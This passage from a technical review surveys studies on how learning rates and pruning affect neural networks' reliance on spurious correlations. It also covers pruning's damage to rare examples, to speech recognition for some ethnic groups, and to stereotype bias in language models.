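A network can be both robust and easy to prune without one property causing the other. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that training with larger learning rates tends to produce both (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025). Their datasets included coloured digits, pairs of digits in which the brighter one was misleading, CelebA and Waterbirds. They measured prunability by removing between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons or filters and recording how much accuracy it kept on data without the spurious correlation. Larger learning rates produced the two properties together at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties did.

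The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that networks usually learn the simple spurious feature first. At that stage the network is right on the majority of examples and wrong on the minority that conflict with the feature. Large training steps make the weights, and therefore the outputs, grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on the minority. Suppose the minority is 25 examples in 1,000. If label times output is 2 on the majority and −2 on the minority, the minority contributes 30% of the total logistic loss. If these values grow to 10 and −10, it contributes more than 99.9%. The minority then determines almost all of each training step, as if the dataset had been reweighted towards it, and these steps reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature.

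Across the datasets tested, the peak share of the training loss that came from minority examples strongly predicted accuracy on unbiased data, as it should if this account is correct. The effect is limited in practice because training diverges when the learning rate is too large.

The mechanism works only if the spurious rule gets some training examples wrong. In the running example at D = 10,000, the vote of the spurious cues classifies every training example correctly, so a larger learning rate would have no confident mistakes to amplify. Although these networks lost less accuracy when pruned, their robustness did not come from pruning, so the result doesn't support pruning as a remedy.

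### Neurons that matter for the minority

Theory suggests that pruning could also help by removing the spare capacity that a network uses to memorise exceptions. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for that capacity in a network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off up to three channels (which they call neurons), choosing those with the largest weights or gradients in the network. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups and up to 2.15 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if these channels store particular training examples.

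However, memorisation can explain only a modest part of this network's failure. Its accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% at test time on landbirds over water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% on waterbirds over land. These are drops of 12 to 13 points, but test accuracy on the majority groups was over 96%. Most of the gap between the minority and majority groups therefore came from the network's failure to fit the minority groups in training.

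In the linear examples, memorisation is spread across a great many tiny noise weights, which pruning by size removes first. But the channels that You and colleagues identified tend to rank in the top 5% by weight size, so the usual methods would keep them until near the end. A method meant to remove memorisation would have to target it specifically.

You et al. also used pruning as a training aid. They repeatedly copied the network, switched off 0.01% of the copy's neurons, and trained the full network to produce features that agreed with the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 16.9 points for a ResNet-50 and 23.8 for a small vision transformer. The gain can't all be attributed to pruning, because the final network isn't pruned and the procedure also changes the loss function and selects the best checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy.

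### Modular weights without modular computation

MRM and SFP both depend on a network keeping its core and spurious computations in separable parts. Pruning makes weights look more separable. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and measured how cleanly its weights split into groups with few connections between them, compared with shuffled copies of the weights. Removing 70% of the weights doubled this measure from 0.27 to 0.54, and removing 90% raised it to 1.03. When the shuffled copies kept the same pattern of zeros, the measure at 70% was only 0.33, so much of the increase reflects which weights were removed.

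The computation didn't become more modular after pruning. For each of 100 classes, the study searched for a circuit, a small set of internal units that can reproduce the network's decisions about that class when every other unit is set to its average value. The original network's circuits contained 15.0% of its units on average. After pruning and retraining, the circuits were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points for the main pruning method, and circuits for different classes shared at least as many units as before. Fine-tuning without pruning accounted for part of the increase in size.

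The circuits seem to identify weights that matter for their classes, because restoring the weights that pruning had removed from a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class. The study didn't test distribution shift or look for spurious features, but its results are evidence against treating sparse weights as a sign that a network has separated its cow detector from its grass detector.

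### Damage to rare and difficult examples

Some researchers tried to use pruning to make networks more robust, while others found that it did harm. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change (of 1,000) |
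|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Their significance test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the result at 30% is close to what chance alone would produce. The effect is clear at 90%. Average accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the classes that lost ground relative to the average lost far more than the others gained relative to it.

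They then identified the pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. At 90% sparsity these were about a tenth of the test set, and even the unpruned networks were right on only 40% of them. In CelebA, pictures with rare attributes were over-represented in this group. But when 85 participants judged ImageNet pictures, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of those in the group, compared with 9% of the others. They also found that 59% of those in the group showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Some of the disagreement is therefore due to ambiguous data and not to pruned networks losing knowledge about rare cases.

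Hooker and colleagues also tested the networks on altered pictures. With 90% of the weights gone, accuracy on pictures with one kind of grainy noise fell by 40% of the unpruned network's value, while for changes in brightness it fell by 8%. The pruned networks were also worse on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs. None of these shifts reverses a known spurious correlation, so the results don't contradict the experiments with coloured digits. They do rule out the idea that smaller networks are more robust in general. (You and colleagues in one place cite this work as finding that pruning helps with rare examples. It found the opposite, as they say correctly elsewhere.)

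The linear theory is consistent with this harm. A network that can no longer memorise exceptions must either learn the core feature or misclassify them. Ordinary pruning involves no reweighting to penalise these errors heavily, and misclassifying a small group barely lowers average accuracy.

Factors other than rarity also make an example vulnerable to pruning. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on text, using two types of language model and eight pruning methods in 9,840 training runs. Pruned and unpruned models disagreed on texts from both common and rare classes. The texts they disagreed on tended to be longer and harder to read, and accuracy fell much more on those texts than it did on average.

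Results for speech recognition are similarly mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports word error rates for seven ethnic groups as a large speech model is pruned more heavily. Light pruning slightly reduced the overall error rate, to 0.98 times its original value, but raised the rate for Black speakers to 1.03 times its original value. At the heaviest level of pruning, error rates were 1.74 times their original values overall, 1.54 times for White speakers and 2.34 times for Native Hawaiian speakers. The increases didn't depend simply on how large each group was in the test data. Black speakers supplied the most recordings and fared worse than average, while the smallest group, speakers from the Middle East and North Africa, fared better. How common each group was in the training data might matter more.

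### Language models

For larger language models, the closest thing to a test of spurious features is a test of stereotypes, which also lead a model to infer an answer from an irrelevant cue. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 questions whose correct answer was always that the text didn't say. They measured how often each model chose the stereotyped answer instead. Random guessing would select that answer a third of the time.

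Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Removing the smallest weights also raised the share, though by less. The other two models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, hardly changed when Wanda removed half of their weights. When it removed 70%, they chose the stereotyped answer 33% and 38% of the time. Rath and Maliakkal count this as amplified bias, but these rates are so close to guessing that the models may have lost the ability to answer, and Gemma's perplexity had risen more than sevenfold. Mistral's result is better evidence of amplified bias, because guessing can't produce 52%. However, it comes from only one model, and nobody knows how strong the stereotypes were in that model's training data.

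Pruning selected neurons can also raise accuracy. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that contribute most to a model's confident answers, on the theory that some of them implement shortcuts. They removed the most influential neurons in a single layer, using accuracy on ten examples from the target task to choose the layer and how many neurons to remove. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 44.9% to 49.7%. Pruning random neurons generally didn't help.

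This repeats the pattern of the coloured digits, where the choice of weights mattered rather than their number. It also has the same advantage as the oracle, because the ten examples come from the task on which the model is then tested. The neurons removed were the most influential ones, which pruning for compression is designed to keep. It is uncertain whether these neurons carried spurious features, because adapting the model to the format of the new task could also improve accuracy.

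Multiple-choice tests may overstate how well pruned models work. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that pruned language models often retain their performance on multiple-choice tasks but fail when they have to generate text. Even within one task, the effect of pruning can be hard to predict. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that, among coding problems a model had consistently solved before pruning, accuracy fell more on those that had needed longer answers.

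None of these studies trains a language model on text with a spurious cue of known strength, prunes it, and then reverses the cue. The biographies that Grunenwald and colleagues used, in which gender predicts profession to a set degree, would suit such a test. The test would need to compare a learned mask, pruning by weight magnitude and random pruning at the same sparsity, and to vary whether the cue is in one word or spread over many.
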